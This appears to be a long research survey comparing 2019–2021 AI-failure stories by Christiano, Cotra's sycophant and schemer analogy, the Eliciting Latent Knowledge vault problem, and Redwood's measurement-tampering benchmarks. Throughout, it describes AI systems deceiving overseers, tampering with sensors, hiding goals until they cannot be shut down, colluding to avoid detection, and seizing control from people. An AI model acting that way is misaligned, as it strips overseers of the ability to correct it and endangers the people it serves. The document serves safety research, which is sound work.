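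Christiano doubted that competition would force such a machine to abandon its owners. He thought it could accumulate resources as fast as any rival and still let the shareholders decide how to use them, since preserving human values should reduce efficiency very little. Critch agreed that the loss would be tiny in the long run, but thought that in the early years organisations that pursued only power would quickly overtake the others, because their creators had failed to agree on limits.

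Critch also distrusts calling a system either aligned or not. He argued that a number very close to 1 isn't 1, and that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic applies if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. It wouldn't apply to a system that asked for guidance whenever it was unsure, but the board in his example has told its machine to stop asking.

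Critch and Christiano disagree less than it first appears. Critch said that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. When asked how the disaster in the April 2021 story could have been avoided, Christiano mentioned deals made in advance and a competent world government as well as better training methods. They differ mainly about where one more researcher would do the most good. Critch would have that researcher work on bargaining between companies or countries, because he thinks companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to do that.

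Rohin Shah reviewed both stories and thought each required both failures. He argued that the stories would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either failure. He leaned towards technical researchers working on alignment, though he thought their interest in a topic mattered more.

Shah's view fits the April 2021 story well. Honest machines would have told people that they were losing track of events, and a joint halt would have given people time to find out what the factories were doing. But a halt has to last until someone finds a better way to train the machines, and a safer machine that is less useful than its rivals will spread only if people agree to use it.

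AI negotiators might be able to broker such a halt while people could still shut everything down. Christiano thought this feasible, although it isn't the remedy he works on most, and he added that it gives people a reason to prepare in advance. Inspectors would still have to find every factory, but they could confirm that it had stopped mainly by seeing that nothing was moving. The story's other safeguards require inspectors to understand a factory well enough to confirm that it is safe.

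In 2026, several people made similar proposals for AI development itself. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Fudan University carries a summary of a report that also finds stopping alone inadequate, because a laboratory that stopped while its competitors advanced would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report proposes that laboratories in several countries stop together, with effective verification.

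### Would the world break down sooner?

Kokotajlo doubted that the world would stay peaceful long enough for the story to reach its ending, because a country might learn to shoot down nuclear missiles or stop caring about a nuclear winter. He also wondered whether seventy years without a major war were partly luck. Christiano accepted that luck might have played a part, but was very sceptical of the idea that the record misleads people because only survivors can look back on it.

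His other reply, that the rapid part of the story is short, is somewhat convincing. For a major war to be as likely as not over three years, the yearly chance would have to be about 21%. That is very high by recent standards, though change has rarely been as fast as it is in the story.

Propaganda is a harder problem. Wei Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who has an AI assistant discuss morality with Christiano in a friend's name for months, until he adopts some ideology and spreads it. Each message would look like normal conversation. Dai feared that if filters blocked anything the friend would not normally say, people could no longer change their minds in unexpected ways, and the filters would steer humanity's moral progress.

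Christiano would have the filter judge a message by its effect on the reader, not by whether the sender seems genuine. Suppose the attacker's machine generates several natural replies and always sends the one that pushes hardest towards the ideology. An equally capable defender can detect which way each reply pushes and, after a few replies, that the errors all point in the same direction. This works less well if the right answer depends on something the other person knows and the defender doesn't. Christiano also expected people to leave the deepest moral questions until after the period of rapid change. He thought defending against manipulation might prove too hard for civilisation, although, like computer security, it didn't look especially hard in principle.

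The story's training method creates a weakness in his defence. An assistant that works for a good hindsight rating has a reason to block a message its owner will later regret reading. But someone who has been successfully converted doesn't regret it, so if the assistant predicts that its owner will end up content, the rating gives it no reason to step in.

Kokotajlo thought society's competence was the least plausible part of the story. Christiano shared the doubt and thought a much messier collapse was also likely. Events in 2026 look more like the messy version. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so there were plenty of reports of these failures. The failures reflect badly on society's competence, but they also give people warnings that the characters in the story stop getting because they repair their accidents so well.

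### What becomes of the people

Christiano thought the machines would either kill people while seizing the sensors or keep them alive but powerless. A reader wondered whether the machines might need people as consumers who go on rating products. The story's training method gives little reason to expect this, because the machines try to get a perfect record, and once they have replaced the data with permanent good news, they no longer need people to supply ratings.

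Christiano's reasons for thinking that some machines might spare people are therefore unrelated to the ratings. The machines might give some weight to many different values, or simply be nice. They might also spare people as part of a bargain with humans they can never meet. A machine might suspect that it is in a simulation run by humans who did solve alignment, and that those humans would reward machines that treated people well. This is speculative, though the machines would give up very little by sparing people.

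He told Filan that the ending would depend partly on how hard people resisted. He expected that, without great care, AI would run most of the militaries that mattered, and humans would be a small minority that it could easily crush. If people tried to switch the machines off, the result could be violence, or manipulation to keep them on course. But he didn't expect people to resist very hard. By default, he thought they would just understand less and less of what was going on.

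Christiano measures the loss by how much of humanity's potential disappears, so survival alone counts for little. He thought the worst possible failure at alignment would lose close to 100% of that potential, though it would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. In the gentler ending, people might live long, comfortable lives and report being happy, but they would have no say in what happened to the rest of the universe and no way to find out what the machines were doing with it.

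## Two other versions from 2021: the flattering employee and the vault with cameras

The April 2021 story covers finance, war, research and law, so a reader who doubts the ending can't easily say which step is wrong. That year, the research group AI Impacts was collecting such stories to test them. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the method. Someone writes a concrete future history, others criticise the unrealistic parts, and the writer revises it until the objections subside. The group especially wanted to check whether abstract claims about extinction or safe outcomes could come true in some specific way.

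Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised a two-day online session in June 2021. Their announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, gives a typical objection: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Kokotajlo had put similar questions to Christiano. One vignette that a reader posted under the announcement ends differently from Christiano's story. In it, AI makes it easy to produce persuasive ideologies on demand, ideologues crowd out researchers, and small civil wars follow. Society struggles to make computer chips as good as the old ones, loses the technology that produced the ideologies, and recovers after many stagnant years. That failure is public and messy, like the collapse Christiano also thought likely.

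Two other works from 2021 leave out nearly all the detail a vignette needs. Ajeya Cotra reduces the failure to a child who has to hire an adult, and the Alignment Research Center reduces it to a diamond in a vault.

### A child hires a chief executive

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult. The child has to hire someone to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as choosing a school. Many people apply, but the child sees no résumés and can't check references, so the child has to choose based on an interview or work trial they design themselves.

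Cotra sorts the applicants by what they want:

- **Saints** want to manage the estate well and look after the child's long-term interests.
- **Sycophants** want to keep the child happy for now, or to satisfy the letter of the child's instructions, whatever happens later.
- **Schemers** have plans of their own and want the company's wealth and power to carry them out.

The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good business strategy from one that only sounds good. If the child chose the adult whose decisions were most like the child's own, the company would be run as a child would run it. The child could also let several adults take charge for a while and compare results such as the bank balance, but a sycophant can do well on that test, and so can a schemer who behaves well until the job is secure.

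Hiring stands for training. In deep learning, developers start with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and give the connections random strengths. They score the network on a huge number of examples, and after each one an automatic procedure adjusts the connections to raise the score. They end up with a network that scores well, but they usually know very little about how it works.

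Cotra illustrates the difficulty with an invented object called a thneeb. Suppose every thneeb in the training pictures is red, and someone then has to decide which of two new objects is a thneeb. One has the same shape in another colour, and the other is red but has a different shape. Most people would go by shape, but neural networks usually go by colour. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network hasn't made an error, and more pictures of the same kind would not push it towards shape.

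### How a sycophant does harm

A sycophant can do great harm without any hidden aim, because it pursues approval and people sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser that learns to put its clients' money into Ponzi schemes, as the adviser in the April 2021 story does. A system that earns approval for developing vaccines quickly might secretly cause the outbreaks it then helps to end. A system that writes news might invent outrageous stories, with faked interviews, because more people read them. More generally, sycophants may hide bad news and alter the cameras and sensors that people rely on.

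The child can also lose control of the company through the same small motive. Suppose the new chief executive loses money in the first year. Honest accounts would upset the child, so the executive makes the results look better, and the next year has to keep that deception hidden too. Anyone who might tell the child the truth now threatens the child's approval of the executive. The child gradually loses every way of finding out that the company needs a new chief executive, even though the executive never set out to take it over.

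People would sometimes discover such behaviour afterwards and give it a very low score. Cotra, like Karnofsky with his Lance Armstrong problem, thinks it very unclear whether this would turn sycophants into saints or just teach them to hide the behaviour better. Christiano assumes in his story that they would learn to hide it.

The two accounts differ in how far ahead the flatterer plans. Cotra's sycophant seeks short-term approval, so the child in her analogy can still grow up and realise the mistake, though quite possibly penniless and powerless by then. Christiano's machines, in the April 2021 story, seek a high rating given in hindsight, after any corrections made years later, so they also have to deceive the people who look back on their work. Cotra's sycophant resembles these machines before their first repairs.

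They also differ about which systems cause the trouble. Christiano's story contains only systems that want to look good, while Cotra takes schemers, which hide goals of their own, just as seriously. Her example is a drug-design system that develops a drive to understand physics and chemistry because this nearly always helped it early in training. Later it learns enough about the world to realise that people are training it and would remove this drive if they noticed it. It therefore behaves exactly as a well-meaning system would until nobody can switch it off.

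A reader asked Cotra whether sycophants were a failure of outer or inner alignment, and pointed to Christiano's stories as the fullest account of a world full of them. The reader noted that developers might write a sensible objective and still get a sycophant, because pursuing approval was easier for the network to learn. Correcting the objective wouldn't be enough in that case. Cotra answered that she had outer alignment in mind, assuming developers simply train a system on human feedback. Another reader considered using "sycophant" and "schemer" as names for the failures in Parts I and II of the 2019 account.

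### Could sycophants keep one another honest?

Cotra lists several questions that divide optimists from pessimists. One that bears directly on the April 2021 story is whether developers could get AI systems to report one another's misbehaviour. Optimists think developers could do this by rewarding the reports, because sycophants want approval and would have a reason to expose schemers and other sycophants. Pessimists expect most systems to be schemers, which don't care about approval and would do better by cooperating with each other once they were collectively stronger than people.

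The April 2021 story has no schemers, but the watchdogs still fail because people can't tell which alarms are true. The optimists' proposal therefore needs judges who can check reports, as well as systems with a motive to make them.

The analogy has weaknesses. A child has no influence over what the applicants are like, but developers shape a network throughout its training. One reader compared this to raising the adults before hiring them, and suggested that developers might spot a future sycophant or schemer early and change its upbringing. Some optimists reject the comparison with employees altogether, because they expect advanced networks to act out of habit or to have goals limited to the task. Another reader worried about a saint who is slightly wrong about what the child needs, which could also be catastrophic. Cotra described her view as fairly unstable but gave significant weight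 to the pessimists' answers.

Later writers paid more attention to the schemers. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* reuses the hiring analogy but is mainly about them. Cotra later wrote a longer story in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which follows a company called Magma from training a powerful model to an AI takeover. She assumes Magma takes only basic and obvious precautions.

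Optimists also expect that a network rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check will keep answering honestly when people are confused or mistaken. Cotra helped examine that expectation in detail three months later.

### The diamond and the predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. The building has a camera and a great many devices for stopping robbers. The owner doesn't know how to operate these devices, so an AI does.

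The main part of this AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. As in the April 2021 story, a search program then looks for actions whose forecast people would judge good.

Some of the actions the search finds will protect the diamond, while others will leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. The people judging the forecast would see the same picture either way. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them. Nobody knows whether sensors can keep up with very capable systems, and an owner who has to keep adding cameras to protect a diamond from his own security system is already in an unstable position.

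Their alternative relies on the predictor's accuracy. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its calculations must account for the tampering somewhere. This knowledge is latent, meaning that it is inside the network but doesn't appear in the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting the network to report it. The owner wouldn't need to understand how the tampering worked. He could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and reject the plan if the answer was no.

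### Two reporters that fit the same data

To get answers, developers give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that people understand everything it does and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody understands.

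Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and answers with that.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *v* be the footage so far, *a* the actions, *w* the forecast footage, and *z* everything the predictor works out on the way to its forecast. For any given question, the two reporters compute

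direct translator: *T*(*z*)

human simulator: *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*)

where *H* is the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the list of actions. *T* is a translation between two ways of describing the world. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, for instance, while a person thinks only in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator would look up the diamond's position and check which of these terms covers it.

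People also supply the training answers, so those answers are *H*(*v*, *a*, *w*). The human simulator therefore matches all of them, but the direct translator matches them only where people are right.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people use it for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
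| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tampers clumsily and takes it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tampers undetectably and takes it | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give different answers only when tampering is undetectable, and people can't add such a case to the training data because they would label it wrongly. Collecting a million more examples like the first three rows wouldn't help, just as more pictures of red thneebs wouldn't teach a network to classify by shape.

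Human labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If someone overlooks a clumsy theft and labels the diamond safe, the human simulator repeats the mistake and gets full marks, while the direct translator loses marks for the right answer. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even if every label is correct.

The human simulator gives the same answers as a sycophant would, but it doesn't have to want anything. In the April 2021 story, people who ask a machine whether a factory makes household goods or weapons may be getting their answers from a reporter of this kind, which gives the answer they would have reached by looking for themselves.

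### A remedy and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then tries to describe a possible situation in which the training produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, even though the predictor has the right information. A single convincing situation, however unlikely, defeats the proposal.

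In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator's plan uses number 9. A watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator knows the plan used number 9 and supplies the correct label. A reporter that imitates the watcher gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so the builder can now use the data to distinguish them.

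The breaker answers with a better human simulator. This reporter imitates a patient watcher who checks all hundred weaknesses, so it also notices number 9. It does as well as the direct translator on every case a human operator can devise. But a more capable AI might rely on a physical fact that no human knows. Even the most patient watcher would find nothing wrong, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

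The builder can try to close the gap by having AI assistants teach people what they don't know. The breaker replies that a network may need far less computing power to learn to predict how a protein folds than any assistant would need to learn to explain why it folds that way. If explaining everything takes much more computing power than training the vault's AI did, developers who insist on explanations will fall behind those who don't. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only a little to the computing power needed for training.

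Besides checking the reporter's answers, the builder can penalise its complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator seems to need only some definitions. If both answer every training question correctly, the penalty would select the simpler one. But the human simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the direct translator may have to grow as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would then select the human simulator.

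This standard is severe, because a counterexample shows that a method could fail without showing how likely that is. Training real networks might tend to produce honest reporters for reasons nobody has yet described. Christiano and colleagues defend the standard on the grounds that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it. They saw many unexplored approaches and hoped to make significant progress towards a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard.

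### Redwood's benchmarks

To study how often simple methods work on real networks, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research built four collections of text, which they describe in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each collection has a trusted and an untrusted part, and a language model learns to predict several imperfect measurements of some outcome. The trusted part contains easy cases in which the measurements are always right. In some cases in the untrusted part, every measurement indicates success even though the outcome was a failure, and the detection methods get no labels that reveal which cases these are.

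The researchers call a true success a real positive. A fake positive is a failure that looks like a success on every measurement. A detection method gives each case a score, and its AUROC is the chance that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For comparison, the researchers also trained detectors on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

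| Collection | The question | The measurements | How the methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in a simulated vault after a short program has run? | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story really earn the profit it was told to earn? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, an analysis of transactions | Three methods beat the baselines but remained far from perfect |
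| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Three features of the edited text | The best method beat the baselines by a fair margin |
| Function correctness | Does a short program do what it should? | Five to ten tests | No method beat the simplest baselines |

The most successful method relies on failed tampering. If someone tampers with two cameras but succeeds with only one, the two pictures contradict each other. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to distinguish cases with contradictory measurements from trusted cases. They then applied it to cases where every measurement reported success. If the model represents successful and failed tampering in similar ways, the probe will detect successful tampering without having been trained on labeled examples of it.

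The probe worked well on the diamonds collection, with an AUROC of 0.93. That collection had 5,000 trusted training programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. A probe for any difference between the trusted and untrusted successes reached 0.91, and a method that excluded some of the untrusted cases from part of the training reached 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the detector trained on true answers, but in another that four did.

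They also tried to set a cut-off that would let through only 5% of the fakes, without using any true answers. The two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But if the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that let through 3.8% of the fakes would also reject about 38% of the real successes. A company that rejected that much good work would be at a disadvantage against one that trusted its measurements.

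The generated stories come closest to the April 2021 story. Their main character is an AI that has to make a large profit by a deadline, such as $1 billion within two years. In some stories it plans to earn the money, and in others it plans to convince the auditor that it has. GPT-4 wrote the stories, worked out what the auditor would find, and supplied the true answers, so the result is about fiction that is coherent by GPT-4's standards. Detectors trained in the simplest ways did worse than guessing on these stories, because something they had learned from the trusted stories led them to wrong answers.

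The approach breaks down on the programs. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A program that doubles the first number passes both. An honest mistake could make a program pass one test and fail another, so contradictory results don't indicate tampering, and the probe has nothing useful to learn from. The models also had trouble predicting the test results.

### What the benchmarks leave out

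A detector that learns from failed tampering needs examples of it. In the April 2021 story, each repair teaches the machines to avoid leaving suspicious evidence, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues foresaw this shortage and suggest that people stage partial tampering, or deliberately train a system to tamper in an environment where it can do little harm. Someone in the story would have to do this early, while people could still recognise what they had staged.

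Nothing in the four collections was trying to escape detection either. The researchers wrote or generated the examples in advance and did not train a system to get past their probes. They expected their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases and called for tests in which an AI has a reason to avoid looking suspicious.

Even a perfect detector would catch only some of the harm in the story. Roger and colleagues consider concrete outcomes that people can measure soon after an action, usually within about a week. For example, people can check whether a power station generates electricity or just buys it and resells it. Research is harder to check, because people may recognise good work only once someone has solved the whole problem. One reader of the benchmarks doubted that anyone could build reliable measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. It is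 also hard to measure whether people are keeping control of their future, even over much longer periods than a week.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers took up the benchmarks. A reader who had used them was disappointed to find only two papers that cited them. Later in 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Redwood's team thought detecting tampering was more likely to succeed, because several measurements of the same outcome give a method more information to use. In 2025, people were still writing about obstacles in the Alignment Research Center's own research programme, such as how to estimate very small probabilities.

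The worst-case problem still appears to be open in 2026. Almost any language model can now serve as a reporter of sorts, because it can answer questions about its work in fluent English. But fluency doesn't show whether an answer comes from direct translation or from a model of what people would believe. EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, notes that asking a model what it thinks is the most common approach, although nobody has a sure way of understanding what trained models believe. Roger and colleagues expected that asking would tend to produce human opinion in the hardest cases, because no training text pairs such a question with an answer beyond human understanding.

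A trustworthy reporter would have helped developers in 2026. If OpenAI could have relied on its agents' answers about what they had done, it would have had a source of information independent of the monitoring in which METR and Redwood Research found a flaw.

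## What the 2021 stories add to the 2019 account

Part I of the 2019 account covers a whole society in a few pages. The 2021 works apply the same idea, that machines pursue whatever people can measure, to cases of very different sizes. The April 2021 story is about the world economy, Cotra's analogy is about one company, and the vault example is about a single diamond.

| | Part I (2019) | April 2021 story | Cotra's child and executive | The vault |
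|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Brief examples from business, policing and lawmaking | A sequence of accidents, repairs, treaties and failed inspections | One hiring decision | One diamond and one question about it |
| Mechanism | Each system pursues its own proxy, and together they resist repair | Every system pursues a good hindsight rating | A sycophant seeks approval now, or a schemer hides its own goal | A reporter gives the answer a person would give |
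| Timescale | None stated | About 3 years | Perhaps until the child grows up | None |
| Ending | People gradually lose their influence | Machines seize the sensors, and people are dead or powerless | The child may be penniless and powerless | The diamond is gone and the owner believes it is safe |

### More to disagree with

Richard Ngo found the 2019 account vague when he reread it, and he wanted to know what would make a failure of many automated systems irreversible. He asked whether the machines would have to control the armed forces or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

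His questions were about Part II, but Christiano's April 2021 story answers them for the case of machines that seek good ratings. By the end, the machines run the army, the factories, the networks and the police. They need little cooperation with one another, since the same false record gives them all good ratings. These answers may be wrong, but they are specific enough for a reader to say where. Christiano had described a world that neither war nor propaganda ruins, so Kokotajlo could object that a war would come first, and Wei Dai that propaganda would.

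Detail can also mislead readers. In 2019, Dai warned Christiano that readers might remember one vivid story and take it for the main or only danger from AI. A reader who later reviewed the April 2021 story praised Christiano for naming the parts he found unlikely, which helps keep people from mistaking detail for plausibility.

### How long it takes

Part I reads as though the decline might take generations. Its last sentence describes a time when people have spread through the stars and today's human values are only one force among many. In the comments, Christiano said the text misleads readers about how long the decline would take, and he called this sentence the worst offender. He expected catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, so things would get worse quickly. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear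 that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He agreed with Carl Shulman that robots would openly take over soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year.

Christiano had left out the takeover because he wanted to describe the last period in which people could still have done something. He also wanted a description that didn't depend on one's view of the singularity. He worried that readers who pictured robot armies would underestimate the problem, because they would look only for an objective that stops machines from killing people.

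The April 2021 story takes about three years, at the short end of Christiano's guess of 3 to 30. He starts counting when the world has become "kind of weird", and much of the range comes from the difficulty of deciding when that is. The rest depends on technology and politics, such as whether rivalry between the United States and China leads to very fast adoption.

The two estimates cover different periods. The year in the 2019 comment is the time from the events of Part I to an open takeover. The 3 to 30 years also include the boom and everything people do to keep it safe. A three-year transition could easily end with a year like the one he described in 2019.

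Christiano finds a faster transition much scarier because it leaves people less time for repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that people need six months to notice a new kind of failure, find its cause and change how they train their machines. They could do this 60 times in 30 years but only 6 times in 3 years. A three-month transition would end before they finished the first repair. AI assistants might shorten the six months, though people would still have to recognise which of the assistants' ideas were good.

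The speed of the transition also affects how valuable it is to do alignment research in advance. If the transition takes three months, people will have to rely almost entirely on the research they already have. Christiano suggested that advance research might be particularly valuable only if the transition were much faster than in his story, or if people responded much worse.

In the 2019 account, Christiano expected that in a very fast transition the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory, because companies would not have had time to deploy AI widely. The automated economy of the April 2021 story therefore needs a transition slow enough for machines to build it but too fast for people to understand it. Three years may be too short to build it. Chip factories and power grids take years to construct today, so the story also depends on robots that build far faster than people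 do.

### Why people can't undo it

Sam Clarke's main question about Part I was why the loss of control should last. He proposed five reasons in 2020, but a later reader thought only the machines' own resistance would be enough. The reader pointed out that YouTube's recommendation program started by maximising clicks, and YouTube then modified it to learn from human feedback. A society that depends on AI may be unable to give it up but could still fix it. The reader also saw no reason why short-sighted incentives or honest disagreement should become much worse over hundreds of years unless the machines sought power.

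Christiano largely agreed. He regarded the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of power-seeking by misaligned machines, and he thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Without it, the bias towards measurable goals might make AI less useful for things like improving governance. He compared that loss to the failures of the education system and didn't consider it an existential risk in itself.

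The machines' resistance is the most important addition to the mechanism. Part I of the 2019 account mentions only that millions of optimisers will together oppose large attempts at repair. In the April 2021 story, they do so physically by seizing the sensors. A perfect record is secure only if nobody can correct it, so a machine that plans far enough ahead has a reason to take control from anyone who might, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

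Cotra's executive reaches the same point in smaller steps, first hiding one bad year and then having to hide the deception. The vault puzzle has no such process, and the owner's reporter can give false answers without resisting anyone. This isolates the problem of getting honest answers but doesn't explain why the owner couldn't replace the system.

### A window onto the world

In September 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover. They say AI has taken over when systems with goals people would consider undesirable make the most consequential decisions about the future. They sort the stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what the systems are trying to do. Many systems improve gradually in both Part I and the April 2021 story, so Clarke and Martin look for the difference between the two stories in the systems' objectives.

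In the 2021 stories, a training objective is like a "sensory window" through which a system views the world. The window might consist of a huge set of camera feeds, together with human feedback and figures such as unemployment, inflation and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make the view look good. A system has to make much of the world good to get a good view through a large, well-defined window, but it can get one more easily if the window is small or vague.

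Clarke and Martin think the window is large in Part I and smaller in the April 2021 story. It is smaller still in Critch's story, where the companies' machines maximise production and don't seek human approval. The systems in Part II have goals unrelated to what their trainers measure.

They infer several differences between Part I and the April 2021 story:

- The point of no return comes earlier in the April 2021 story, because machines need less ability to take control without anyone seeing it.
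- Warning shots are more likely or more severe, because more accidents can happen outside the window.
- The machines are less likely to leave anyone alone. In Part I, Clarke and Martin put the chance that some people survive at perhaps 50%, because killing everyone would show up in what the systems measure. They think a narrower window would be easier to fool.

### Is the window really narrower?

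This reading doesn't fit the April 2021 story well. Its characters have satellites, recordings of auditors' email, and a hundred cameras that can watch the link to another camera. They are also more competent than Christiano expected. Part I mentions much simpler measures, such as profits, reported crimes and how secure people say they feel. If the size of the window means how much people measure, the window is larger in the 2021 story.

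Clarke and Martin's reading works better if the important difference is how easily machines can tamper with the sensors people rely on. In 2019, Christiano told Shulman that in the most likely failures people would prevent crude tampering for a long time. In the April 2021 story, alignment is harder than he expected, and the machines eventually tamper with the sensors on a vast scale. The sensors in that story could therefore show people more and still be easier to tamper with. That would help explain the worse ending, but it doesn't establish that the point of no return comes earlier, since the machines have to deal with every extra camera.

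A follow-up that Martin wrote with Clarke's help makes the claim about timing harder to accept. It treats the machines in Part I as needing practically no ability to take over, because people keep handing them power and eventually lose control. The machines in the April 2021 story need skills such as hacking, and perhaps control of drones, to seize the sensors, so they can hardly need less ability than the machines in Part I, which don't have to seize anything.

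A machine has little reason to avoid an accident that doesn't affect its score, but the inference from this to warning shots leaves out a step, because an accident warns people only if they find out about it. In the April 2021 story, people add whatever they find out to later scores, so there are a few warnings early on, such as the faked factory report, and then fewer and fewer. Clarke and Martin acknowledge that their inference depends on developers deploying systems that can't yet foresee that an accident would get them shut down. A discussion under their post describes how even the early warnings might disappear. If the factory's and auditor's systems both realised that people would eventually discover their collusion, they might behave well until they were much more capable.

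Martin's follow-up also describes the April 2021 story as ending in certain extinction. But in the story, people end up either dead or completely powerless, and Christiano considered both outcomes likely. People's chance of survival may be lower than in Part I, but Clarke and Martin give no calculation for their 50%, so nobody can say how much lower.

The two posts also disagree about competition. In the original comparison, Clarke and Martin argue that competitive pressure probably has to be stronger than in Part I, or progress faster, to explain why people ignore so many warnings. The follow-up concludes that pressure is weaker, because people coordinate on so many repairs. But the arguments concern different decisions. A country that halts alone becomes militarily irrelevant, whereas one that adds cameras and audits gives up very little, so competition can be strong enough to prevent a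 halt and still allow many repairs. States that slow down fall behind in Part I too, so neither text requires the pressure to differ from Part I.

### A continuation of Part I?

The April 2021 story may end worse only because Christiano continues past the point where Part I stops, until the sensors fail. He had said in 2019 that Part I described the last moments in which people could have avoided disaster, that an open takeover would follow, and that the protection against sensor tampering would eventually break down. The 2021 story includes all of this, and people in it have more sensors because they have had longer to build them.

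This explains the similar beginnings and different endings without assuming a narrower window. But Christiano also said that alignment was harder and the outcome worse in the story than he expected in reality, so he can't have meant it only as the likely continuation of Part I.

About three weeks after Christiano published the story, a reader in *AMA*, his online question-and-answer session, asked why humanity had gone extinct, supposing AI had caused it. Christiano said his best guess was something like the story, but with people who didn't even follow the best available practices. Machine learning systems would generalise badly over long periods, so their forecasts wouldn't show how likely a general collapse was. Everyone would be yelling about how badly things were going while the world kept drifting further off course.

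Christiano's best guess about what would happen differs from the April 2021 story. It leaves out the seizure of the sensors, and its watchdogs would give people fairly good arguments for why things were bad. In the story, people fix every problem that a machine can explain to them, so only incomprehensible ones remain. Christiano expected people to fix only the most obvious problems. The rest would still be fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently. His guess shares the gradual decline in Part I of the 2019 account, though people would see much more of what was going wrong.

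Shulman doubted that a partial loss of control could last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Another reader objected that partly aligned systems might pursue the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, unless people could check the systems' solutions.

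Shulman could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan kept control of its own AI and robot army, and both kinds of state surviving. The April 2021 story has no such safe region, because its machines try to make every record look good, and a country with working sensors and an honest AI could expose them.

### How far repairs can carry people

In a follow-up, Martin asks how "hackable" alignment is, meaning how well people can align systems by correcting one failure at a time. If patches work even for the most capable systems, people can keep adding them and stay safe. If patches hardly work at all, many accidents will happen early and may persuade people to slow down. Martin thinks the most dangerous case is in between, where patches work well on weaker systems and then stop working. Each success gives people a reason to deploy more machines and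 let them make more decisions, so when the patches eventually fail, the systems are more capable and have more power.

Both Part I and the April 2021 story fall into this middle range. Martin places the 2021 story closer to the bad end, because people try harder to repair their machines and still get a worse result. But as far as people can see, the repairs work extraordinarily well. So whether a problem can be patched depends on whether people count fewer reports of trouble as success.

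The case where patches hardly work is safer only if people also react to the accidents. Martin compares two precedents. Governments did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have given a temporary advantage, but the world kept burning more fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. The reaction depends largely on how long after the profit the damage appears, and on whether it falls on the people who profited. In the April 2021 story, the boom is profitable immediately and the worst damage stays hidden for years, so fossil fuels are the closer comparison.

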